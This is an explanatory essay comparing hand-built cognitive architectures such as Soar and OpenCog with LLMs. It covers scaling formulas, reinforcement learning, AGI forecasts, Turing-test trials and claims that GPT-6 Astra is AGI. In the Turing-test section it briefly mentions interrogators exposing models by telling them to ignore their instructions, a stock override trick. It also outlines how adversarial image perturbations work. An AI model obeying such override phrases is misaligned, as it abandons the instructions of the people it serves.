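Soar's developers knew that writing knowledge by hand was an obstacle. *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2021) calls access to new knowledge a "long-standing barrier for practical cognitive systems". Researchers had built better tools for writing rules, made agents learn from experience, and taught them through conversation. Conversation worked, but it was tedious because the user had to explain everything. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (Kirk, Wray and Laird, 2023) concluded that none of these approaches had supplied knowledge routinely and cheaply on a large scale.

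Adding modules was also slow, because each new module can interact with all the existing ones. Five modules form 10 possible pairs, and ten form 45. Soar and OpenCog need fewer connections because their modules pass information through a shared memory, but a new module can still disrupt the old ones by filling that memory with data they cannot use. The modules added to Soar in 2008, for example, did not all run together at first.

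An LLM gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes. The text covers cups, aircraft and contract law, and one training procedure works for all of it. Nobody has to translate it into rules or decide which module it belongs in. But the text contains errors and contradictions, and it leaves out facts particular to one user. Kirk, Wray and Laird give the example of a robot putting away a can of beans. An LLM can suggest a cupboard or a pantry, but its training text doesn't include which of them this household uses.

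Like Soar's developers, Zhu and Simmons used an LLM as a source of knowledge for their agent, which carries out kitchen tasks. *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024) reports that this agent was more efficient than one based entirely on an LLM.

### How prediction improved with size and data

LLM developers could also estimate in advance how much a larger model would improve. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results to the formula

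L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>,

where L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

The team used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight. But its published fit of this formula implied a ratio of about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart and found the reason. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published numbers worse. Their new estimate is

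L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>,

which implies about 20 tokens per weight, in line with Chinchilla.

For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974.

Doubling both size and data multiplies the second term by 0.786 and the third by 0.776, so the loss falls to

L = 1.817 + 0.064 + 0.058 ≈ 1.940.

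The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so this step requires four times as much. It raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.4%. Halving the part of the loss that developers can reduce would take nearly 50 times the computing power.

Improvements this small can include large gains on a few important tokens, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, so a drop of 0.034 could include about 15 gains of this size. But developers could not tell from the formula which abilities a model would gain, so they had to test it to find out.

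The formula is also less accurate far from the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the small and large training runs grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that lets size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error by about two thirds when predicting for larger models and by more than half when predicting for more data, but hardly at all for the most distant predictions. These criticisms concern the exact shape of the curve, and neither paper's results suggest that larger models stop improving.

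### What later gains came from

Scaling up training on text was the main source of progress from 2018 to 2023, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI used about a million times more of this training for GPT-4 than for GPT-1. It used ten times more again for GPT-4.5, but soon retired that model. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths with known results or code with tests.

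In a typical version, the model attempts the same problem 16 times. Suppose four attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program adjusts the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn methods that nobody demonstrated. People still have to supply the problems and the checker, but not the solutions.

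Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time studying how far this can go. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)<sup>k</sup>),

where C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and k is 1. It reaches 40% when C equals M, 47% when C is twice M and 52% when C is four times M.

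Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the curve's ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it further. Most of the experiments used a fairly small model and maths problems, so they do not show that the same curve holds for work that is hard to check.

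Researchers disagree about how long reinforcement learning can drive progress. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computing power when running a model. He argues that developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for training on text. Its reinforcement learning could therefore grow only about 27-fold before using as much computing power as the text training. The research institute Epoch AI replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

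Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, OpenAI improved its models through further training, mainly reinforcement learning. The firm says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with training on text, so it can make progress with both kinds of training.

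### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a general explanation for this kind of history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods have been general ones that make use of more computation. Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps in the short term. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes the ones that rely on built-in knowledge. For example, the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Some developers now make a similar claim about agent scaffolds, which they expect to shrink as models improve.

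Soar fits the lesson fairly well. Its method of deciding is general, and a faster computer would let an agent simulate more moves before acting. But most of TacAir-Soar's ability came from rules that people wrote for it, and more computing power would not have added a tactic that the rules left out. IDA, the predecessor of LIDA, depended on hand-written codelets in the same way.

ACT-R is meant to predict human behaviour, and the evidence for Sutton's argument is mixed on that task. The language model Centaur beat specialised cognitive models, which supports Sutton. But CORE, which combines explicit ideas about memory with training on human choices, then beat Centaur in most studies. This suggests that built-in knowledge can still help when it is correct and the rest is learned from data.

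NARS is harder to fit into Sutton's argument. Wang built in rules of inference but almost no knowledge of the world, so NARS is a general method too. But the published comparisons with Q-learning do not show whether it improves much with more computation, because they did not vary the computing power.

OpenCog includes the kind of method that Sutton recommends, since MOSES searches for programs and can try more of them on a faster machine. But Goertzel's team built in a theory of how the parts of a mind should cooperate. MOSES also shows a weakness in Sutton's argument. A method can be general and use a lot of computation without getting very far, and researchers cannot tell in advance from his argument which general method to choose.

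LLMs also learned from an enormous amount of human knowledge. For these systems, the lesson applies mainly to knowledge that people have to put into a program by hand.

### Money, staff and hardware

The AGI community can reply that its designs never had a fair chance, and the difference in resources is enormous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million in recent 12-month periods. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's computing costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers.

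Spending on the architectures is harder to establish, but it appears to have been far smaller. Hyperon's developers tested their distributed Atomspace on five servers in 2023. Even if each server had held eight graphics chips and run for a year, renting the chips at $3 an hour each would have cost about $1 million. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost nearly 5,000 times as much. Staff were also scarce, with Patrick Hammer working on both ONA and OmegaClaw.

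The way LLM companies spend their money strengthens the reply. Only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. OpenAI could therefore test many ideas and abandon the ones that failed, while a small team with one design and a few servers could not. However, some experts surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference doubted that large amounts of funding would help much.

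The community also points to hardware. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, do this very well because they carry out many simple operations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Matching rules and following links in a network of facts are much less regular tasks. A team like OpenCog's probably could not have developed a new chip for them, since doing so typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years.

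But Hooker's history also gives a reason to doubt this defence. Symbolic AI was the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, helped by LISP and Prolog, programming languages designed for logic. Several specialised computers of the 1980s also favoured these languages. Suitable hardware for neural networks arrived about three decades after researchers had invented most of the necessary methods.

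Ordinary processors, which run rules well, also became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Soar began in the early 1980s, so it benefited from most of this speedup without needing special chips. Yet in 2022 the largest Soar systems were still those from the 1990s. The extra speed let agents react faster and use larger memories but added little to their knowledge, whereas a thousandfold increase in computing power would have greatly improved an LLM.

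### Whether there was a curve to extend

A lack of money explains why nobody built an enormous Soar or OpenCog, but not why nobody showed that a medium-sized one was predictably better than a small one. Small language models take little compute to train. Training one with 70 million weights on 5 billion tokens, the low ends of Hoffmann and colleagues' ranges, needs about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. One H800 graphics chip running at a quarter of its top speed would finish in under two and a half hours. Developers could therefore use small models to show that larger ones were worth paying for.

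The architectures did improve with experience, but mostly within a single task. ACT-R models get faster at recognising sentences, a Soar agent stops deliberating about a puzzle it has solved before, and ONA learns to hit more balls in Pong. These gains don't show that a system will do better at a task it has never encountered. Rosie, the Soar agent that learns from instructions, probably came closest to showing this, since it learned many different tasks. If earlier lessons shortened later ones at a steady rate, its developers would have had something like a scaling curve. But the time people could spend teaching Rosie still limited what it could learn.

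More funding would have bought Soar more rules, but each rule would have cost roughly as much as the last and helped little outside its own field. It is less clear how much more funding would have helped OpenCog, since general intelligence might appear only once all of OpenCog's parts are present. But a funder would then have to pay for the whole system before seeing much evidence that it works.

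The strongest point in the community's favour is that neural networks would also have looked like a poor investment for much of their history. A funder in 1990 who wanted to see steady improvement with size could easily have rejected them, because hardware then made deep networks impractical to train. Once scaling results for LLMs were available, investors had good reason to choose them over hand-built architectures, which had no such results. That lack of results is weaker evidence that no version of NARS or OpenCog could ever have grown in the same way.

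## What the community forecast in 2009 and what happened

In March 2009, long before LLMs attracted large investments, 21 people at the second AGI conference gave dates for the arrival of human-level AI. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked them about four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge in a written conversation that it is a person
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine years old
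- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond human intelligence.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 11 of the 21 respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Seventeen respondents said they were actively doing AI research.

### When they expected each milestone

The median forecasts were that AI would have a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reports these figures in its summary *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). It warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic about timing than other experts.

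The respondents' best guesses differed a lot. According to a blog post with the same title as the article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), 15 of the 21 expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and seven expected Nobel-quality science by the 2020s. Eleven expected superhuman AI by the 2040s, but nine said it would never come. Even the most pessimistic respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of reaching some of the milestones within a few decades.

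The seven who chose the 2020s for Nobel-quality science look right. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof is surely work of that quality.

### How long a Turing test should last

Whether AI has passed the Turing test depends partly on the length of the conversation. Some survey respondents asked which version to consider and were encouraged to think of a one-hour test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks. AI Impacts says it is unclear which version the other respondents had in mind.

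In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a five-minute Turing test with 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who guessed would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

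The machines were three LLMs and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the LLMs received a prompt to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human.

| Machine | Prolific participants (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76 | 69 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65 | 45 |
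| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47 | 26 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42 | 28 |
| ELIZA | 27 | 18 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25 | 17 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. LLaMa won 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention, and the interrogators usually recognized it as a machine.

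These results are good evidence that an LLM can pass a five-minute test, but weaker evidence about its intelligence. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, yet it did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the persona, but its win rate was only 36% without the persona. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and when they explained their choices, they cited a witness's style more often than its knowledge or reasoning.

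An hour would make the test harder to pass. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, so a one-hour game at the same pace would contain more than 100. The most accurate interrogators said something strange to see how the witness would react, or used a known trick such as telling it to ignore its instructions. Few people tried either in five minutes, but many more might in an hour.

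Even a small risk of being exposed as a machine grows with the length of the game. If GPT-4.5 had a 5% chance of clearly giving itself away in any five minutes, and won 77% of the games in which it did not, it would win 73% of five-minute games, as in the experiment. But it would have only a 54% chance of lasting an hour without a slip, so it would win about 42% of one-hour games. With enough games, this would count as a failure. The 5% is invented, and a lower figure could let the model pass, so only a long trial can show whether it would.

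If a five-minute test counts, AI passed 15 years before the median date. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 20% chance of a pass by 2025, so the result was not a great surprise. If the test has to last an hour, Jones and Bergen's trials do not show a pass, which would also fit the forecast. The forecast was therefore reasonable but hard to prove wrong by 2026, because only a pass before 2020 would have been strong evidence against it.

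### What the respondents got right and wrong

The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but they disagreed on the order of the other three. One expected third-grade schoolwork to come first, because better language processing might let a program pass the exam without being as intelligent as a child. This was a good prediction. LLMs could answer third-grade exam questions well before GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, and they still made mistakes that a child would not.

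Another respondent expected Nobel-quality science to come before the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person. The predicted order was wrong if the five-minute test counts, but the reasoning was fairly sound. GPT-4.5 needed instructions to act like a particular kind of young person in order to pass. Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know.

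*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal paper on the survey, reports as one of its main findings that most respondents favoured an integrative design. Of the techniques listed, which included neural networks, probability theory did best, but none had strong support from more than a few people. General capability then came first from a single technique, the training of LLMs, which had a wide range of abilities before developers combined them with other software.

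The respondents also doubted that money would help much. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, they changed their predicted dates by only a few years. (Because of a typo, some saw a figure of $1 billion.) Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Several feared that so much money would slow the field, for example because scholars would spend their time on administration. Others recalled that well-funded projects built around a single approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, had failed.

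Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have benefited from the money. The doubts were wrong about LLMs, which improved steadily with larger training runs, but may have been right about the hand-built designs that many respondents knew best. Several respondents recommended modest grants for many groups with different approaches. That policy would probably have supported some work on neural networks, but no group would have had enough money to train a model like GPT-4.

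Most respondents thought that AGI probably did not need robotics, while a few thought robotics would lead to AGI fairly soon. The majority were right, as LLMs have since acquired most of their abilities without a body.

### Later polls and Goertzel's own deadline

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked four groups a harder question: when would a machine be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person? One group consisted of people who had attended the 2012 AGI conference or a related meeting on AGI's impacts. The table gives the median dates from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

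| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The AGI attendees gave the same 10% and 50% dates as the most-cited authors, but put the 90% date ten years earlier. This is some evidence that the AGI community's forecasts were not extreme, though authors who took AGI seriously may have been more likely to reply.

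Academics polled at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI had been much more sceptical. Of these, 41% thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. That question set a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, but the speed of progress since 2020 fits the AGI attendees' views better.

One respondent at AGI-09 predicted that in thirty years (2039), computers would probably be able to do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour.

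Goertzel forecast a much earlier date for his own approach. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed using one architecture for video games, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and learning to write programs. They expected that working on all these at once would keep the system general. They thought the project could reach human-level AGI in "a decade or less", though they acknowledged that its timing was very hard to predict.

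Goertzel's project had not produced human-level AGI when that decade ended in 2024. By then, his team was rebuilding OpenCog as Hyperon. In 2026, Hyperon's agent framework, OmegaClaw, still relied on an LLM to coordinate its reasoning. The plan to cover several fields with one architecture was sounder than its schedule. LLMs now hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems with one kind of network, though Goertzel did not expect that kind of system to lead to AGI.

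### The 2012 roadmap

Forecast dates gave researchers little help in comparing their designs. In October 2009, members of the community met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to work out what an AGI should be able to do on the way to human-level intelligence. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel was one of its twelve authors.

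They started with two lists by John Laird, who co-created Soar, and Robert Wray. One list describes suitable conditions for testing a system. The environment should be complex and changeable, with patterns over short and long periods, and other agents should affect how well the system does. The system should face varied tasks that are new to it, have limited computing power, and persist for a long time instead of starting afresh for each task.

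The other list has twelve requirements for the architecture. The system must take on new tasks without reprogramming. It must use symbols and hold a large and varied store of knowledge, including beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, knowledge tied to a particular sense such as sight, and knowledge about its own thinking. It must be able to think briefly or at length, depending on the time available. It must also learn in many different ways, gradually, as it works.

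One of Laird and Wray's requirements was a fixed structure for all tasks, which is the usual idea of a cognitive architecture. Adams and colleagues revised this requirement to let the structure change, even dramatically, as long as the system makes the changes itself.

LLMs do well on new tasks and varied knowledge, both of which Soar's developers found very difficult. LLMs do worse on gradual learning, though notes and other software can partly compensate.

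The roadmap also lists 14 broad areas of ability, from perception and memory to social interaction and building things. A team whose system did well in half of these areas, across several scenarios, could claim very substantial progress, and one whose system did well in 90% could claim to be close to the goal. Adams and colleagues stressed that this was a rough guide, and they saw that a team might cheat by combining separate narrow programs, one for each test. This is less of a worry with an LLM, because the same network handles most of the tasks.

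Adams and colleagues count seven scenarios for testing an AGI. They describe six in detail, and their chart also shows an employment test by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson.

### Unfamiliar video games

In the video game scenario, the system receives only the picture, the sound and the score, and can only press the buttons on a controller. It has to play many kinds of games, including some its developers have never seen. It learns the rules by experimenting, and the time it takes to learn counts towards its result.

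ARC-AGI-3 is close to this idea. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter for OpenAI's models. According to the AGI Society, it used fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group on 96% of the levels. The number of actions matters because a system could also succeed by trying actions at random until something worked.

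The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The adapter preserved Astra's own reasoning from earlier moves but did not solve the puzzles for it. The higher score is therefore a fair measure of what Astra can do under good conditions. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same help.

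Astra has gone a long way towards meeting this scenario, but ARC-AGI-3 does not cover all of it. The roadmap's hardest examples include Half-Life and Tomb Raider, in which the player must navigate three-dimensional scenes and react quickly. ARC-AGI-3 has much simpler graphics and counts the player's actions instead of the time taken.

### Preschool, stories and school

The preschool scenario can use a real robot or a character in a virtual world. The AI plays with blocks, throws balls, acts out roles and talks with a teacher. In one example task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves the room and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the AI has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

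Psychologists have used puzzles like this for decades, so an LLM has probably read many versions during training. A right answer would be much better evidence if the AI had watched Sam and Ben in a preschool without anyone describing the scene in words. Other tasks need a body. For example, a teacher might move the robot into a pose, let it stand up straight, and then ask it to repeat the pose. Astra's published results do not include anything like this.

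Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, is confident that someone will find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. He had not yet named such a task, so this is a prediction. Much of the evidence is weak on this point, since most of Astra's scores come from tests that are hard for adults.

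For reading comprehension, the AI works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same tests as the children. It has to judge texts as well as understand them, for example by spotting false information or asking why an author left something out. Current LLMs are far beyond this level with ordinary text. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, which it could not have done without understanding the questions.

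The curriculum begins with picture books, which may be harder for an LLM than the chapter books that follow because most of the story is often in the pictures. The reader has to recognise the same character on every page and work out from a single pose what she is doing. A high score on written questions is weak evidence that an LLM can do this.

The scenario for stories and scenes tests the same link between words and pictures in both directions. The AI might watch a cartoon and retell it in words, or turn a written story into a film. Astra can do something similar to the second task. OpenAI says the model can build a 3D city scene and an animated car transmission with ordinary design software, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But a transmission has no characters with feelings or intentions, so this does not show that Astra can tell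 which events in a story matter.

In the school scenario, the AI joins a real high-school class as a character on a big screen. It receives the textbook electronically and can get the other information it needs as symbols, so it does not have to understand video or speech. It must work through the textbook from easy problems to hard ones. Researchers would also assess how it approaches problems, how it gets on with the other students and whether they learn more with it in the class.

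Astra is well past high-school level in mathematics. It scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But the scenario is supposed to test learning, and an LLM has already been trained on many school textbooks. A fairer test would use a subject invented for the purpose, with its own textbook and exercises. Testing the social part of the scenario would require a real classroom.

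### Coffee and paid work

The roadmap's main physical scenario comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot could ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks on the door, explains why it has come and waits to be invited in. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee as the householder likes it, and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has no special knowledge of robots.

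Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be very difficult to fake, because developers could store details of every coffee machine on the market but could not program every movement for every kitchen. A robot that could pass would probably be able to learn other household jobs too. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the great majority of homes after a week of practice.

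LLMs have made part of the test easier because they can understand a remark such as "the coffee's in that cabinet over there" and suggest where to look if nobody has said where the coffee is. The kitchen robot with a Soar agent and two LLMs achieved most of its goals without human help, but the robot was simulated and did not have to pour hot water from an unfamiliar pot.

For physical robots, the AGI Society cites Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of data from many kinds of robots, and the RT-X models trained on it, which can transfer skills such as picking up and moving objects from one robot to another. This is an important step, but a robot with all those skills could still fail to find the kitchen or to notice that it had knocked on the wrong door. The society also cites Waymo's driverless cars, whose crash rates Waymo's researchers have compared with those of human drivers. The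 cars show that AI can work reliably among people, but they are not progress toward a robot that can make coffee.

The society says people have tested Astra in areas including reasoning, computer use, programming and science, but it lists no work with a robot. Astra's results therefore don't show whether it could pass the coffee test.

Nilsson's employment test is broader still. He argued that human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted one system that could learn thousands of jobs by being taught, rather than a separate program for each job.

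Astra's scores on computer tasks are high but uneven. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores do not directly measure the share of jobs Astra could do. A system that completes 70% of the tasks in an office job may still need a person to find and correct the other 30%, and many jobs involve physical work that these tests leave out. On this evidence, Astra does not yet pass Nilsson's test.

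### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. A few days later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI was here. Huang noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Both men had a commercial interest in saying that AGI had arrived.

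The AGI Society published its assessment on 10 September. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or said what evidence would be enough. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. A survey at the 2020 AGI conference supplied several, including the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a test in which a robot studies as a student. Another was the Lovelace test, which a machine passes if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

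The society also included newer measures, such as how long a task an AI can complete on its own. Another measure, a Google DeepMind framework, rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. This framework suits Astra better than a single yes-or-no answer, since Astra's scores range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. The test has ten very different tasks, and they agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they set a pass mark before anyone claimed to have met it.

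For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the AGI Society lists evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. Jones and Bergen's trials, for instance, used GPT-4.5. They found that a persona prompt made a large difference to the same model's performance, and OpenAI may have trained Astra in ways that make it less willing or less able to pose as a person. Astra therefore might not do as well as the earlier models, though it is reasonable to expect that a newer model would.

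The society makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Astra only helped check the proof, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it. A claim about one system needs results from that system. Otherwise, a company could combine the best results from several models and describe an AGI that nobody can use.

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best direct evidence for Brockman and Huang, because it tests how efficiently Astra learns something new. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warned that even a near-perfect score should not count as proof of AGI. The AGI Society adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on some other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

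OpenAI's charter sets a standard much like Nilsson's, under which AGI would outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. She is right by that standard, since Astra's published results include no physical work and show that it still fails many computer tasks. The case for calling Astra an AGI is stronger under a definition that covers only mental tasks, but Brockman and Huang would have to say which tasks they meant and how well a system must perform them.

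## The community's case against deep learning and how it has fared

Members of the AGI community criticised deep learning years before ChatGPT appeared. They first objected to networks that recognise images, and later to LLMs. AI has since done things the critics thought it could not do, especially in mathematics, but some of the weaknesses they described remain.

### Brittle image recognition

Goertzel presented *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?* at the 2015 AGI conference. The paper concerns two failures of neural networks that usually recognised images well. The networks could classify random data, with high confidence, as a familiar kind of object. They could also mislabel a picture they had labelled correctly before it was changed in ways too small for a person to notice.

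Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because the network adds up so many inputs. Suppose its score for "cat" is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score will lower it by 15 in total. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can exploit them in a similar way.

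Goertzel suspected a deeper cause, which was that networks did not internally break an object down into an arrangement of parts, as a person can break a face down into eyes, a nose and a mouth. He proposed designing networks to do this, and he expected networks without this ability to be hard to combine with the other parts of an AGI.

*The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence* (Özkural, 2018) praised deep learning's "outstanding results" but also reviewed its known failures and called for more modular designs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reported that trick images had curbed many researchers' enthusiasm by suggesting that the intelligence of deep networks was "alien" and "brittle".

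Goertzel's prediction about combining systems has not held up well. Soar's kitchen robot used proposals from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Hyperon's OmegaClaw agents combine an LLM with two logic engines. The parts of these systems exchange text, so the other components can use information from the network without access to its internal states. In 2015, no network generated text well enough for this to be an obvious solution.

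### Invented facts, model worlds and other minds

In his 2023 paper, Goertzel argued that improving systems like GPT-4 step by step would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though LLMs might become an important part of such a system. He granted that LLMs had exceeded almost every expert's expectations. In 2015 he had written that nobody had yet got abstract reasoning or complex language processing out of systems like neural networks alone, and he now acknowledged that this was partly out of date. Because he expected later models to fix particular mistakes, he based his case on the pattern behind them. In his view, an LLM stores knowledge as "a huge repository of special cases" and mostly recombines what it has seen before.

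His first complaint was that LLMs invent facts. A ChatGPT user had asked for references on the mathematics of lists and received five, none of which existed. In another case, ChatGPT said that a law professor had harassed a student on a class trip to Alaska and cited a newspaper article, but neither the trip nor the article existed.

Goertzel blamed hallucination on the way LLMs learn to predict text. A plausible book title is a likely continuation of a request for references, even if the book does not exist. He thought developers could reduce the problem, for example by training the network together with a store of facts, but he believed a full solution needed a system designed to compare its ideas with reality.

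Developers have since improved models in other ways, using reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of likely ones, and scaffolds, which let a model look things up or run a program. By mid-2026, Goertzel agreed in an interview with Shapira (*Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*) that a code interpreter or proof checker now provides the contact with reality that an LLM lacks, though he still considered LLMs very bad at this on their own. The disagreement is therefore mainly about work that no program can check.

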